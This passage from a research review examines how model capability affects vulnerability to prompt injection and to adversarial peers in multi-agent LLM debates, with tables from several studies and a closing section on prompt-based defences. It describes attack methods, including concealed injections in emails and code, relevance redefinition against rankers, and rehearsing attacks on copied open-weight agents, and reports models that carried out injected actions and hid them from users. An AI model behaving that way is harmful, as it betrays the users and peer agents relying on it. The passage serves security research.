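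Cheng and You conclude that larger models are more persuasive, but size explains only some of the results. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but was hardly more persuasive. All of these models are much less capable than current ones. The models argued for debatable opinions, so the results do not show how well each would argue for a statement that the reader has good reason to consider false.

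The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to persuade the Llama 3.1 8B reader. They then tested it on two readers that it had not met in training. This table gives the average change in rating after three rounds:

| Reader | Writer: Llama 3.2 3B | Same writer after training | Writer: DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
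| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Training closed about 70% of the gap between the small writer and DeepSeek-R1 when Mistral was the reader, but less than a quarter with the other two readers. Ju and colleagues' trained insider had a much larger advantage over the same model without training, and it had practised on records of the group it later attacked. General capability is therefore only one source of persuasive power, and an attacker who knows the audience may need less general capability.

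The choice of reader mattered even more than the writer's training. The untrained 3B model shifted Mistral slightly further than DeepSeek-R1 shifted Llama 3.1 8B. The three readers are similar in size, so size does not explain their differences. Mistral may be swayed by almost any argument, in which case a stronger writer would make little difference.

### What changes in a group

Every comparison in this section pairs one attacker or writer with one defended model, and none varies the capability of both inside a multi-agent system. Becker and colleagues did not run debates between different models, and the false passages in their debates came from Llama, the least harmful of their three writers. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025) presents its work as relevant to multi-agent systems, but it also studies one model trying to jailbreak another. The effect of a hidden aim differed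 greatly between attacker models in Smith and colleagues' forum, but the forum had only two research agents, so no other peers could influence them.

Capability may help an attacker less in a group than against a single agent. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker could test 320 texts because the defended agent was reset after each attempt and remembered none of the failures. An adversarial agent in a debate has only a few rounds, and its peers can reread its failed arguments and see other messages that may contradict it. In a chain, the next agent usually rewords the content before passing it on, so careful phrasing may influence only the first reader.

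An attacker could avoid some of these limits by rehearsing. If the agents run on an open-weight model, the attacker can download it, build a copy of the group and test any number of messages on the copy before sending one to the real system. The attacker's capability would then matter during the rehearsal, where the defenders cannot see the failed attempts.

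## The capability of the defended model

A more capable model should be harder to mislead in some ways and easier in others. It knows more, so it should recognise more false claims. It also keeps better track of the user's request, so an instruction that doesn't belong to the task should stand out. But it also follows instructions more reliably and is better at finding reasons why a claim might be true. Developers want both skills, but an attacker can exploit them.

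Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were generally harder to jailbreak. This may not hold for injected instructions, which can call for actions that look routine.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. Participants could see the conversation so far, knew which action they had to trigger, and wrote text for a place an attacker could control, such as a marketing email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check urgent emails, and the injected text has to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Most scenarios also required that the agent's final answer give the user no sign of the attack.

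Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because participants could keep trying, they still succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

These rates count only attempts in which the model both took the harmful action and concealed the attack in its answer. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed the attack in about 53% of those cases. Opus concealed the attack in only 24% of the cases where it took the action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore took the action about 8 times as often as Opus, compared with 17 times when concealment is also required.

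The researchers compared the success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to see whether capability explained the differences. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.73 to 0.29, so capability could still help considerably.

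Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because Kimi can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the scenarios in which agents operate a computer screen, where attacks on Gemini succeeded most often (16.2%).

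The Claude and GPT models had notably lower rates than most others. Within the Claude family, the rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% on Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. However, of the three, only Haiku ran with its reasoning mode on.

Models from one developer share data, methods and safety training, so comparing model families in the competition can't isolate which of these helps. Capability without suitable training seems to offer little protection, since capable open-weight models such as Kimi K3 resisted injected content in fewer than 10% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios.

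### Attacks that transfer, and a newer model

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded only 1–5% of the time on Opus. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus and succeeded 1% of the time on Sonnet, but 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

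Part of this asymmetry is inevitable, because a robust model resists most attacks wherever they come from. Comparing attacks on the same target is more informative. Nearly every model was more vulnerable to attacks that had beaten a robust model than to attacks that had beaten a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks that beat robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain the difference, since an attack that succeeds against Opus has already passed a harder test. The evidence from Opus rests on few attacks, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

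The rerun included Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. The attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because the set includes attacks chosen for having worked on the older one. But at most 369 attacks were chosen this way, and without them the older model's rate would still be at least 36%.

A larger problem is that nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive attacks are a stricter test, and even the much newer Gemini 4 Argon did not resist all of them. Dziemian and colleagues also share successful attacks with the developers of the models concerned, so later models may learn to resist those attacks without becoming equally resistant to new ones.

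### When the stronger model complies more

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. The agents ran commands in an isolated environment, where they could encounter injected instructions in files, settings or terminal output.

The researchers measured attack success in two ways. GPT-4o mini judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and scripts checked for concrete traces, such as changed credentials. The first column of the table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed when not under attack, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

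| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Injection influenced the agent | Scripts found traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

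Injections influenced GPT-5 about three times as often as they did the smaller GPT-5-Nano. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often treats an injected instruction as a prerequisite for the task and carries it out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would seldom notice a problem.

Across models, the judge's success rate correlated only weakly and negatively with MMLU-Pro scores (r = −0.28), and the published plot leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Size had no consistent effect either. Larger Llama and Gemma models were less vulnerable than smaller ones, but larger Qwen models were more vulnerable.

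*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models were more consistently vulnerable. A ranker is a model that sorts search results by their relevance to a query. The injected text sits inside a document and either instructs the ranker to choose that document or redefines relevance so that the document qualifies.

The researchers had each model reorder 100 search results per query, with injected text in every irrelevant document. They scored the top ten with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant results are near the top. The losses below are averages over both kinds of injection, placed at the start or the end of the document.

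| Model | Score without attack | Average loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Larger models generally lost a greater percentage of their scores, so the trend isn't fully explained by better rankers having more points to lose. Gemma 3 4B lost 40% of its score and the 27B model lost 76%. Among the Qwen models, the loss rose from 55% for the smallest to 74% for the 14B model, then fell to 66% for the 32B model.

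The effect of model size depended on the kind of injection. When the models chose between two documents, one of which ended with the injected text, the direct order succeeded more than 85% of the time on every Qwen3 model tested. Redefining relevance succeeded 3% of the time on the 1.7B model and 8% on the 8B model, but 98% on the 14B model and 95% on the 32B model. Smaller models may resist this attack because they don't understand the new criterion well enough to apply it. The 0.6B model doesn't fit this explanation, since the attack succeeded on it 75% of the time.

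In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with instructions injected into otherwise harmless data. The injections' success rate was 32.1% for the 0.5B model, 37.5% for 1.5B, 37.1% for 3B, 47.0% for 7B and 42.5% for 14B. The rise up to 7B is fairly clear, but the 4.5-point fall at 14B is less so, because chance alone could produce a difference of that size with 480 prompts. The 14B model was also the only one the researchers ran in a compressed form, which may have changed its behaviour.

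### Wrong hints

The most striking result in favour of a weak model facing injected claims comes from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026). GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 attempted the 100 longest problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, each with a wrong hint. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, while GPT-5.1 adopted it 8 times. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01).

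GPT-3.5 never gave the hinted wrong answer on long problems, which Chang attributes to inability. To justify a wrong answer, a model has to construct a plausible path to it from the problem, and GPT-3.5 may not manage this when the problem is long. It made many other mistakes, solving only 43% of these problems, compared with 76% for GPT-5.1.

On a broader and easier set of 500 problems, the order was reversed. GPT-3.5 adopted 68.0% of wrong hints when prompted directly and 87.0% with one form of step-by-step prompting. GPT-5.1 adopted 11.4% with another form. Problem difficulty may not explain the reversal, because Chang also prompted GPT-3.5 differently on the two sets. GPT-5.1, which apparently had the same kind of prompt on both, adopted similar shares of wrong hints (8.0% and 11.4%).

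Chang also tested GPT-5.1 with correct hints on the easier set. With ordinary prompting methods, it accepted all of them, so its low acceptance rate for wrong hints doesn't come from ignoring hints in general. Chang gives no figures for correct hints with GPT-3.5, so that model's 0 out of 100 could mean that it ignored all hints, whether correct or not.

Accuracy also poorly predicts whether a model will keep its answer when challenged. In a separate test of causal reasoning, Chang told models, without giving any argument, that their answers might be wrong and asked them to reconsider.

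| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 100.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with far more correct answers than GPT-3.5 but ended with far fewer (27.3% compared with 87.2%). In Khurana and colleagues' experiment, the harm that citations did to true claims likewise had no clear relation to model size.

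### Inability and resistance

The success rate of an injected instruction is the product of the steps that Guo and colleagues told apart:

success rate = share read × share accepted once read × share carried out once accepted

Suppose a weak and a strong model both read an injected instruction in 90% of runs. The weak model accepts it 60% of the time but carries it out in 20% of those cases, for a success rate of 10.8%. The strong model accepts it 15% of the time and carries it out in 95% of those cases, for a success rate of 12.8%. Judged by success rate, the strong model looks slightly more vulnerable, although it accepts the instruction only a quarter as often.

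Several low rates in these studies have little to do with resistance. Gemma 3 1B's score did not drop under attack because the model could hardly rank documents even without one. It scored 0.23, while the keyword search that had supplied the results scored 0.51. Attacks on Flan-T5, an older Google model, had a 0% success rate when it had to output a complete ranked list, but it never produced a valid list, even without an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in *INFUSE* (3.2%), but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut its runs short.

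One remedy is to record acceptance separately from success. When human reviewers checked the *INFUSE* judge, they sorted runs into three groups. An agent had complied if the injection changed what the agent did or decided, even if the agent then failed. It had recognised and refused the injection if it showed that it knew the instruction was illegitimate, and it was unaffected if it did neither. Of the 151 runs without compliance, 34 showed recognition and 117 did not. These runs over-represent cases on which the automated judges disagreed, so the proportions don't describe the whole benchmark.

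*INFUSE* reports two success rates, which allow a rougher version of the same check. One comes from a judge told to count influence on the agent's decisions, and the other from scripts that required a concrete result. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scripts' rate is less than half the judge's, which suggests that the model often tried to comply and failed. For GPT-5, the two rates are almost equal.

Failed attempts don't explain GPT-5-Nano's low rate, however, because the judge's figure should include them and is still only 8.4%. Nano may have accepted fewer instructions or read fewer of them. Both measures also make mistakes. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs that people labelled as compliance. The scripts sometimes counted actions an agent would have taken anyway, which may be why they found more successful attacks on GPT-5.4 than the judge did.

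Another remedy is to compare only models that can do the work. Yu, Xing and colleagues drew their conclusion about size from models that completed at least 90% of tasks without an attack, which excluded the smallest Qwen. This filter is useful but imprecise, because the injected action can be much easier than the user's task. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of ordinary tasks in *INFUSE*, yet the scripts found traces of the injected action in 16.2% of its runs. Many of those actions needed only one command or a one-line edit.

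A more direct control would have the user openly request the action the attacker wants. If a model can't carry it out even then, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence that it resisted. For injected claims, pairing each wrong hint with a correct one serves the same purpose.

### Similar ability, different resistance

Comparisons between models of similar ability are better evidence that training is important than the competition's correlation is. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 completed equal shares of ordinary tasks, but injections influenced GPT-5.4 about half as often according to the judge, and about a quarter less often according to the scripts. In Yu, Xing and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are close in size, both completed every clean task. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on Qwen and 27.1% on Llama, a wider gap than between any two sizes of Qwen.

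The largest contrast is between two rankers, Flan-T5-XL and Llama 3.1 8B, which both scored 0.69 without an attack. Under attack, Llama's score fell by 0.41 while Flan-T5-XL's didn't fall at all, so inability can't explain Flan-T5-XL's resistance in this test. Yin and colleagues suggest that its architecture helps, because one part of the model reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. The two models were also trained differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

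The software around a model can also affect how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple command-line agent and replayed them against the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second try in the original agent too, as many attacks did when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on models where they had previously succeeded. Without a repeat in the original agent, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the software.

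## Groups that mix stronger and weaker models

Designers sometimes combine different models in one debate, hoping that each will catch mistakes the others miss. This works only if agents with wrong answers accept corrections from their peers, and an adversarial agent exploits the same tendency. The model that could correct an agent most often may also be the best at misleading it. The agent sees only messages, so it can't easily tell a strong honest peer from a strong attacker.

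### The same seat, honest or hostile

Nilayam and colleagues measured both effects by changing one member of a three-agent debate. In the baseline, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B debate 262 difficult mathematics problems and revise their answers four times. In the second version, gpt-oss-120b replaces one copy and answers honestly. In the third, it replaces the same copy but defends a plausible wrong answer, as described in the first section.

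The researchers ran the same comparison with GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, and with two very small models, Llama 1B and Gemma 2B, on school mathematics. They ran every debate three times. The results for the mixed groups count only the two original agents' answers, not the outsider's.

| Original agents | Third member | Answers changed at first revision | Harmful-revision rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
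| Llama-3.1-70B | Another copy | 12.3% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Another copy | 17.9% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 20.6% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 18.4% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B | Another copy | 38.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
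| Llama 1B | Honest Gemma 2B | 42.9% | 74.9% | 43.7% |
| Llama 1B | Adversarial Gemma 2B | 48.6% | 86.8% | 33.2% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, final accuracy was 20 points lower with an adversary than with a third copy of the model, yet the harmful-revision rate (the share of changed answers that end up wrong) was almost the same. The rate does not reflect this damage because the agents changed their answers more than three times as often with the adversary. As a share of all answers, harmful changes rose from 11.0% with the third copy to 39.8% with the adversary. With the honest outsider, they rose only to 14.8%, while changes to the correct answer rose from 1.3% to 27.3%.

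GPT-4.1 gained less accuracy from the honest outsider and lost almost none to the hostile one. Llama 1B lost about twice as much accuracy to the hostile outsider as it gained from the honest one.

### How likely an attack would have to be

A designer who adds an outside model may not know whether an attacker controls it. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how high the probability of an attack could be before the addition does more harm than good. They call the fall in the harmful-revision rate with an honest peer the bonus, and the rise with an adversarial one the penalty. If the peer is hostile with probability q, the addition lowers the expected rate as long as

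(1 − q) × bonus > q × penalty, or q < bonus ÷ (bonus + penalty)

For Llama-3.1-70B, the bonus is 89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points and the penalty is 90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9 points. The break-even probability is 53.9 ÷ (53.9 + 0.9), or about 98%. Taken literally, this result means the designer should add the outsider even if it is almost certainly an attacker.

This advice is wrong if the designer cares about correct answers. If the outsider were hostile with 90% probability, expected final accuracy would be 0.1 × 71.1 + 0.9 × 21.8 = 26.7%, which is 15 points below the baseline. The penalty of 0.9 points leaves out the increase in the number of harmful changes. Using final accuracy for the bonus and penalty gives quite different thresholds:

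| Original agents | Break-even from harmful-revision rate | Break-even from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.4% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 96% |
| Llama 1B | 76.5% | 34% |

The 96% figure for GPT-4.1 is unreliable because it depends on a penalty of only 0.3 points. Adjusting for small differences in the groups' initial accuracy lowers the figure to 87%.

The formula also gives a lost correct answer the same weight as a missed correction. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is lower where new errors are more harmful. The formula also treats the probability of an attack as fixed, although an attacker who can choose which agent to take over would have reason to pick the most influential one. The penalty is based on a simple attack by an agent with a fixed instruction, and a trained insider like Ju and colleagues' could lower the threshold further.

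### What a peer can supply

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same researchers, examines why the gain from an honest outsider varies so much. It separates two quantities. The peer's advantage is how many percentage points more accurate it is than the receiving agents on the same questions, before any discussion. Reception is the share of cases in which a receiving agent that starts with a wrong answer has the right one after reading a peer that started with it. Across nine pairings of models and tasks, their product closely matched the gain at the first revision:

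gain ≈ 1.09 × advantage × reception

The advantage counts as zero if the peer is weaker. The pairings include the three combinations in the first table:

| Receiving agents | Honest peer | Peer's advantage (points) | Reception | Gain at first revision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b | 36.0 | 71.0% | 28.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | 4.3 | 83.1% | 4.8 |
| Llama 1B | Gemma 2B | 23.3 | 17.9% | 5.0 |

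GPT-4.1 readily adopted correct answers from gpt-oss-120b, although it could gain little from them. Llama 1B could have gained much more from Gemma 2B's correct answers but seldom adopted them. The Llama 1B result comes from one run of 100 problems.

The close fit is partly arithmetic. If the peer knows everything the receiving agent knows and more, its advantage equals the share of questions that only the peer gets right. Multiplying that share by reception gives the share of questions corrected, which is nearly the gain itself. The researchers therefore tested the formula more strictly by keeping Qwen2.5-7B as the receiving agent and replacing one honest peer with a stronger one. The gain was 7.9 points with Gemma-3-12B, which had an advantage of 9.1 points, and 16.9 points with gpt-oss-120b, which had an advantage of 21.5. Reception hardly changed (62% and 60%). The researchers fitted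 the formula to the other pairings and predicted the gain with each peer from the reception measured with the other. It predicted gains of 6.6 points for Gemma-3-12B and 15.1 for gpt-oss-120b.

Adopting a peer's correct answers doesn't help much if the peer is weaker overall. On 300 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Gemma-3-12B agents debated with Qwen2.5-7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate. The Gemma agents still adopted Qwen's correct answers in 62.5% of the relevant cases. Compared with a debate among Gemma copies, the share of wrong answers they corrected was 9.7 points higher, but the share of correct answers they lost was also 9.3 points higher. The net gain was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

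### Does a stronger peer mislead more?

The researchers conclude that the risk from a hostile peer depends on its advantage in strength in the same way as the benefit from an honest one. In the six pairings with a stronger peer, making the peer hostile raised the share of correct answers lost at the first revision by an average of 10.2 percentage points compared with a debate with no outsider. In the three pairings with a weaker peer, the average increase was 0.4 percentage points.

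However, the choice of receiving model could explain this difference. In three of the six pairings with a stronger peer, the receiving agents were Llama models, which lost 11 to 25 points more than they did without an outsider. The receiving agents in the other three, GPT-4.1 in two and Qwen2.5-72B in one, lost only about 1 point more, even though the peer's advantage over Qwen was 14.7 points. No pairing with a weaker peer had a Llama model as the receiving agent. The averages therefore can't show whether stronger adversaries are more dangerous or Llama models are easier to mislead.

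The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B as the fixed receiving agent avoids this problem, but the stronger adversary also followed its instructions more reliably. After the first exchange with an adversary, Qwen had abandoned 2.6% of its correct answers when the adversary was Gemma and 6.0% when it was gpt-oss-120b. But Gemma kept to its wrong answer through the whole debate in only 69% of cases, compared with almost 100% for gpt-oss-120b. The adversary's prompt also contained both the correct answer and the wrong one to defend, so the adversary did not need to be able to solve the problem. Greater capability could therefore help it only by making it argue better or follow its instructions more reliably.

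By the final round, an honest gpt-oss-120b had raised Qwen's accuracy by 21.4 points relative to a debate without outsiders, and a hostile one had lowered it by 6.2. Adding the outsider therefore raises expected accuracy as long as the chance that it is hostile is below 77%. This threshold can be much lower when the receiving agents are already accurate but easy to mislead. Llama-3.1-8B solved 87% of the school mathematics problems alone. At the first revision, an honest Qwen2.5-7B peer raised its accuracy by 3.6 points, while a hostile one lowered it by about 20, as inferred from the published rates. The threshold for that group is about 16%.

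Across the nine pairings, an honest peer raised the share of wrong answers corrected by 20.4 percentage points on average, while an adversary raised the share of correct answers lost by about 7 points. Qu and colleagues found the opposite imbalance, but they used six simulated peers that gave no reasons. Whether a peer is worth the risk also depends on how many answers the agents start with wrong and how many correct. In the Llama-3.1-8B example, they had few wrong answers to correct and many correct ones to lose.

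A designer who trusts the stronger model can also ask it directly. In the pairings with a stronger peer, a complete debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one answer from that peer. Even in the best round, the group's majority answer beat the peer's single answer in only three of nine such pairings. These nine include three from the follow-up tests with Qwen2.5-7B.

### An honest outsider in a compromised group

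An outside model could also help a group that already contains an attacker. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* tests this by starting with three copies of one model, one of which is made adversarial. It then replaces one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b, so the group still has one adversary and two honest agents. The table gives the flip rate, the share of questions that every honest agent answered correctly at first but at least one got wrong by the end.

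| Original model and task | No adversary | One adversarial copy | Adversarial copy and honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The outsider lowered the flip rate in all three settings, and in two of them the rate fell below that of the group without an adversary. The harmful-revision rate also fell, from 87.2% to 43.7% for Llama and by smaller amounts for GPT-4.1.

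On mathematics, the adversarial copy had almost no overall effect on GPT-4.1. Over the whole debate, it led agents to finish with wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided in 78 cases, and kept agents from changing correct answers in another 78. The researchers also varied the adversary's message in this group, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and the flip rate showed no consistent trend. However, the adversary did so little harm overall that the test could hardly have detected any added harm from better arguments.

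The researchers describe the result as evidence that diversity can be a defence. But gpt-oss-120b differs from the original agents in both family and ability. It solved about 80% of the mathematics problems alone, compared with 44% for Llama-3.1-70B and 76% for GPT-4.1. The experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of ability, because no group included a stronger honest model from the same family or an equally able one from a different family.

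The way the researchers count also favours the outsider, because its own answers are part of the results for these groups. Suppose that each honest Llama agent independently loses a correct answer with probability f. With two such agents, the flip rate is

1 − (1 − f)² = 30.8%, so f = 16.8%

Replacing one of the two Llama agents with an agent that never loses a correct answer would lower the flip rate to 16.8%, even if the other Llama agent stayed just as easy to mislead. Having one fewer agent that can be misled could therefore account for more than half of the fall from 30.8% to 6.1%. The real share is uncertain, since copies of one model often make the same mistakes. The two groups' flip rates also cover different questions, because the mixed group's rate includes only those that both Llama and gpt-oss-120b solved at first.

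Accuracy is better evidence that the outsider helped the Llama agent itself. After the first revision, the honest agents answered correctly in 40.6% of cases with the adversarial copy and 76.3% once the outsider had joined. The second figure averages one Llama agent and gpt-oss-120b. Even if gpt-oss-120b had answered everything correctly, the Llama agent would have needed 52.6% accuracy (2 × 76.3 − 100) to produce that average. If gpt-oss-120b kept its usual accuracy of about 80%, the Llama agent reached about 73%. For GPT-4.1 on science questions, the honest agents' accuracy hardly changed (69.1% and 70.2%).

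A small test in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* comes closer to isolating the effect of diversity, because the honest outsider was weaker than the agents it joined. In a group with two honest Gemma-3-12B agents and an adversarial Gemma, Qwen2.5-7B replaced one of the honest agents. The researchers scored only the remaining honest Gemma on MuSiQue questions. Compared with the all-Gemma group, its accuracy was 5.0 points higher after the first revision but 3.0 points lower at the end, and chance could explain the final difference. This was a single run with one pair of models, so diversity may still help in other groups. There is considerably better evidence for adding a strong honest peer than for adding one that is merely different.

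The same experiment shows that an adversary doesn't need to be stronger than its targets to reduce their accuracy. By the end of the debate, an adversarial copy of Gemma had reduced the honest agents' accuracy by 9.5 points. The weaker Qwen reduced it by 4.5 points in the same role, although its effect after one exchange was too small to detect.

### When agents must infer ability from the message

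A stronger model's messages might be persuasive because they contain signs of expertise, even when the prompt doesn't describe the sender's status or track record. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One agent read short answers from five peers and made the final decision. Up to three of the peers were adversaries that argued for the same wrong option, giving one-sentence reasons. The researchers varied the model behind the adversaries, using model size as a rough measure of expertise. The table shows the final agent's accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions.

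| Adversaries among the five peers | Final agent: Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 46.6% | 41.6% |
| Three Qwen2.5 7B | 29.9% | 37.4% | not tested |
| Three Qwen2.5 14B | 22.6% | 31.3% | not tested |
| Three Gemma 3 4B | not tested | not tested | 32.4% |
| Three Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| Three GPT-4o mini | 25.4% | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Three GPT-4o | 25.2% | 35.1% | 27.9% |

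Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger model was the more effective adversary, but ability did not reliably predict effectiveness across families. GPT-4o answered about 56% of these questions correctly alone, more than any other model in the table, but misled the final agents less than Qwen2.5 14B or Gemma 3 12B did. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find messages from their own family more persuasive, but this can't fully explain the result, because Gemma misled the Qwen agents about as much as Qwen2.5 14B did. GPT-4o may also have written less convincing falsehoods for another reason, such as its safety training.

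When there was only one adversary, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 14B agent stayed between 46.5% and 46.9%, whichever model the adversary ran on. Part of the effect in the larger groups may come from the final agent's instructions, which told it to combine the peers' views into a single conclusion without explaining its reasons. An agent with these instructions may follow a majority because it interprets this as its task.

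A more capable final agent was also susceptible. Ko and colleagues used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the final agent and GPT-4o for the adversaries. On questions about race and ethnicity where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98.6% with two adversaries to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

### Groups that dilute their strongest member

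More capable agents do not always have more influence over a group. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash on the Moon. One agent in each team was made the expert by giving it human experts' reasoning about every item. In the shipwreck task, the team's ranking error was 56% higher than the expert's own, and 59% higher when the other agents knew which agent was the expert. The other agents often proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and in the Moon task, teams that compromised more did worse.

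In another version, one agent had the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team. The final ranking was only slightly worse than without that agent. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise weakens a saboteur's influence just as it weakens an expert's, but they did not test this explanation. It may also apply mainly to rankings, where an agent can move an item halfway towards a peer's position. Two answers to a mathematics problem usually have no middle ground, so an agent has to keep its own or adopt the other.

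Pappu and colleagues' results on question-answering benchmarks give less support to the idea that teams waste expertise. They report that teams of different models fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that picks a correct member whenever it has one. Compared with the best single model, however, the teams were at most 2 points less accurate on four of the five benchmarks, with 100 questions in each. On the fifth, a set of mathematics problems, they were 10.5 points less accurate.

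The sabotage test used only GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and no honest member had expert information. So it doesn't show whether a team would also dilute the influence of a saboteur that the other members believed to be the expert.

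## Defences and what their protection depends on

A developer can warn an agent about attacks, train its model to resist them, have another model inspect the agent's incoming messages, or write ordinary code that limits what the agent can do. Each of these defences relies less than the one before it on the judgement of the agent under attack. Warnings take the least effort, but a warning that protects one model may fail on another. A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who can try again.

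### Warnings and false memories

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) compared four defences that only add text to each agent's prompt. The researchers tested them in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager and an engineer that could run code on the robot. Shortly after work began, an attacker sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five. The attack succeeded if any agent then ordered the robot to cause an explosion. The researchers tried 12 instructions three times each, so each model's robustness figure comes from 36 simulations.

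Two of the defences were instructions to the agents. The passive instruction was to beware of suspicious messages, and the active one was to beware of them and also work against the spread of malicious instructions. The other two defences, called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a malicious request on an unrelated matter. In the passive vaccine's memory the agent only refused the request, while in the active vaccine's memory it also warned the other agents.

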